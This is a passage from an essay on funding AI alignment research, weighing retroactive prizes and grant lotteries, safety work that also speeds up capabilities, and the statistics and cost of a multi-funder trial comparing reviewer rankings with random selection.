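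Work that looks useless at first would get ten chances, and early winners would still be paid quickly. The juries would be independent only if later members were willing to reject their predecessors' views. The scheme also stops paying after ten years, which is too soon for the slow research programmes that Gillies describes.

Delaney gives two reasons a funder might prefer to pay later. AI systems may eventually be able to help with the judging, though the results on proposals suggest they are not ready yet. A donor whose investments are growing quickly could also pay much more later than they could grant now, perhaps more than twice as much.

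Another reply is that this works only if the donor expects a better return than the researchers do. For example, the certificate for the earlier $50,000 project promised an average payment of $63,000 after two years, which was worth about $52,000 to an investor who wanted 10% a year. It would be worth $63,000 / 1.5² = $28,000 to an investor who could earn 50% a year elsewhere, and the project would not go ahead. If the donor's money also grew by 50% a year, the donor could promise more, but the increase would only make up for the wait.

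### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Some alignment research may also speed up AI development. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that significantly harmed a model's general abilities, but not methods that improved them. A retro funder that used their scoring rule would pay the full amount for a method that made a model safer, even if the method also helped the model do something dangerous.

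A retroactive funder could deduct an estimate of the harm from the reward, but people in the field disagree about how large the harm is. Suppose everyone agrees that a result is worth $300,000 for safety, but one group thinks it does $400,000 of harm by speeding up AI progress and another thinks it does $50,000. A funder from the first group would pay nothing, while one from the second would pay $250,000.

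A lottery's veto raises the same issue, since much practical safety research could make AI more capable. Reviewers would need to name a specific dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons.

A retroactive funder also needs a way to judge work in private. If it rewards only published papers, a team that discovers something dangerous has a financial reason to publish it. Delaney considers public prizes a poor fit for sensitive areas.

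### A trial that funders could run

Alignment funders could learn something about a lottery before holding one. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) describes a "shadow experiment", in which a funder awards its grants as usual and calculates what a lottery would have done. The Natural Environment Research Council's simulations were of this kind.

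The AI Security Institute could do this with its 101 shortlisted proposals. If ten of them came from economics, a random draw of 60 proposals would fund 5.9 of those ten on average, and two or fewer about 1% of the time. If the reviewers had funded two, they almost certainly rated economics below the other fields, rightly or wrongly.

A fuller trial could work as follows:

1. Several funders agree on an entry standard and a narrow veto for dangerous projects, and invite applications for grants of about $50,000.
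2. Reviewers score every eligible proposal on their own, before any discussion, and the funders keep all the scores.
3. A computer draws half of the pool at random, and the funders support those projects.
4. After one year and again after three, outside judges assess the results without knowing the original scores or who did the work.
5. The funders compare the success of winners from the top half of the reviewers' ranking with that of winners from the bottom half.

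The funders should publish their definition of success before the draw. They could count a project as a success if at least two of three judges would have paid for it had they known how it would turn out.

Suppose 20% of the low-scoring projects succeed and 35% of the high-scoring ones do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the funders would need the following number of projects in each group:

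(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 135

That makes 270 funded projects from a pool of 540. A more obvious trial would choose some projects by rank and others by lot, but it would need about 600 projects per group. In this example, ranking would pick the top half, which succeeds 35% of the time, and a draw would pick from both halves, which together succeed 27.5% of the time. That gap is smaller, so detecting it takes more projects.

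The trial would also need to be larger if the judges were unreliable, because their errors would narrow the gap between the reported success rates. If they missed a fifth of the real successes and mistook a tenth of the failures for successes, they would report true rates of 20% and 35% as 24% and 34.5%.

| What the trial compares | Success rates | Projects needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high scorers, with perfect judges | 20% and 35% | 135 |
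| Low and high scorers, with unreliable judges | 24% and 34.5% | 290 |
| Projects chosen by lot and by rank | 27.5% and 35% | 600 |

Stafford and colleagues show how impractical such trials can become. They imagined a British health research programme that compared a lottery with its usual committee and measured the benefit to patients. The trial would need 132 funded projects in each group to detect a moderate difference with 90% power. A single large funder would take 7.3 years to award the grants, and the final results would arrive about 17 years after the start. They therefore recommend that funders work together and consider outcomes they can measure early.

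Alignment funders would have to cooperate too. The Alignment Project funded 60 projects in its first round and Schmidt Sciences made 27 grants in 2025, so neither could supply enough projects for the trial alone. But the trial's 270 grants would cost $13.5 million at $50,000 each, less than the roughly $20 million that Lightcone Commons planned for its first round. The funders would have spent the $13.5 million on research anyway. Assessing every project once would add about $490,000 if three judges each spent four hours per project at $150 an hour.

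Measuring early makes the trial quicker, but judges who share the reviewers' assumptions would then tend to confirm their scores. Repeating the assessment after three years would help a little. Choosing judges from rival schools of thought and from neighbouring subjects such as economics and cognitive science would help more.

The original reviewers should also assess the results. If outside judges see many successes among the low scorers and the reviewers see few, the two groups value different things, and the funder can investigate whether the reviewers share an error. If both groups see few successes, the low scores were probably right, at least on current evidence.

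The trial would still not cover proposals that failed the screening. For another $1.5 million, the funders could exclude any of these that might be dangerous and add 30 of the rest at random. If none of the 30 succeeded, the true success rate among such proposals would probably be below 10%. A handful of successes would suggest that the screening was rejecting good work.
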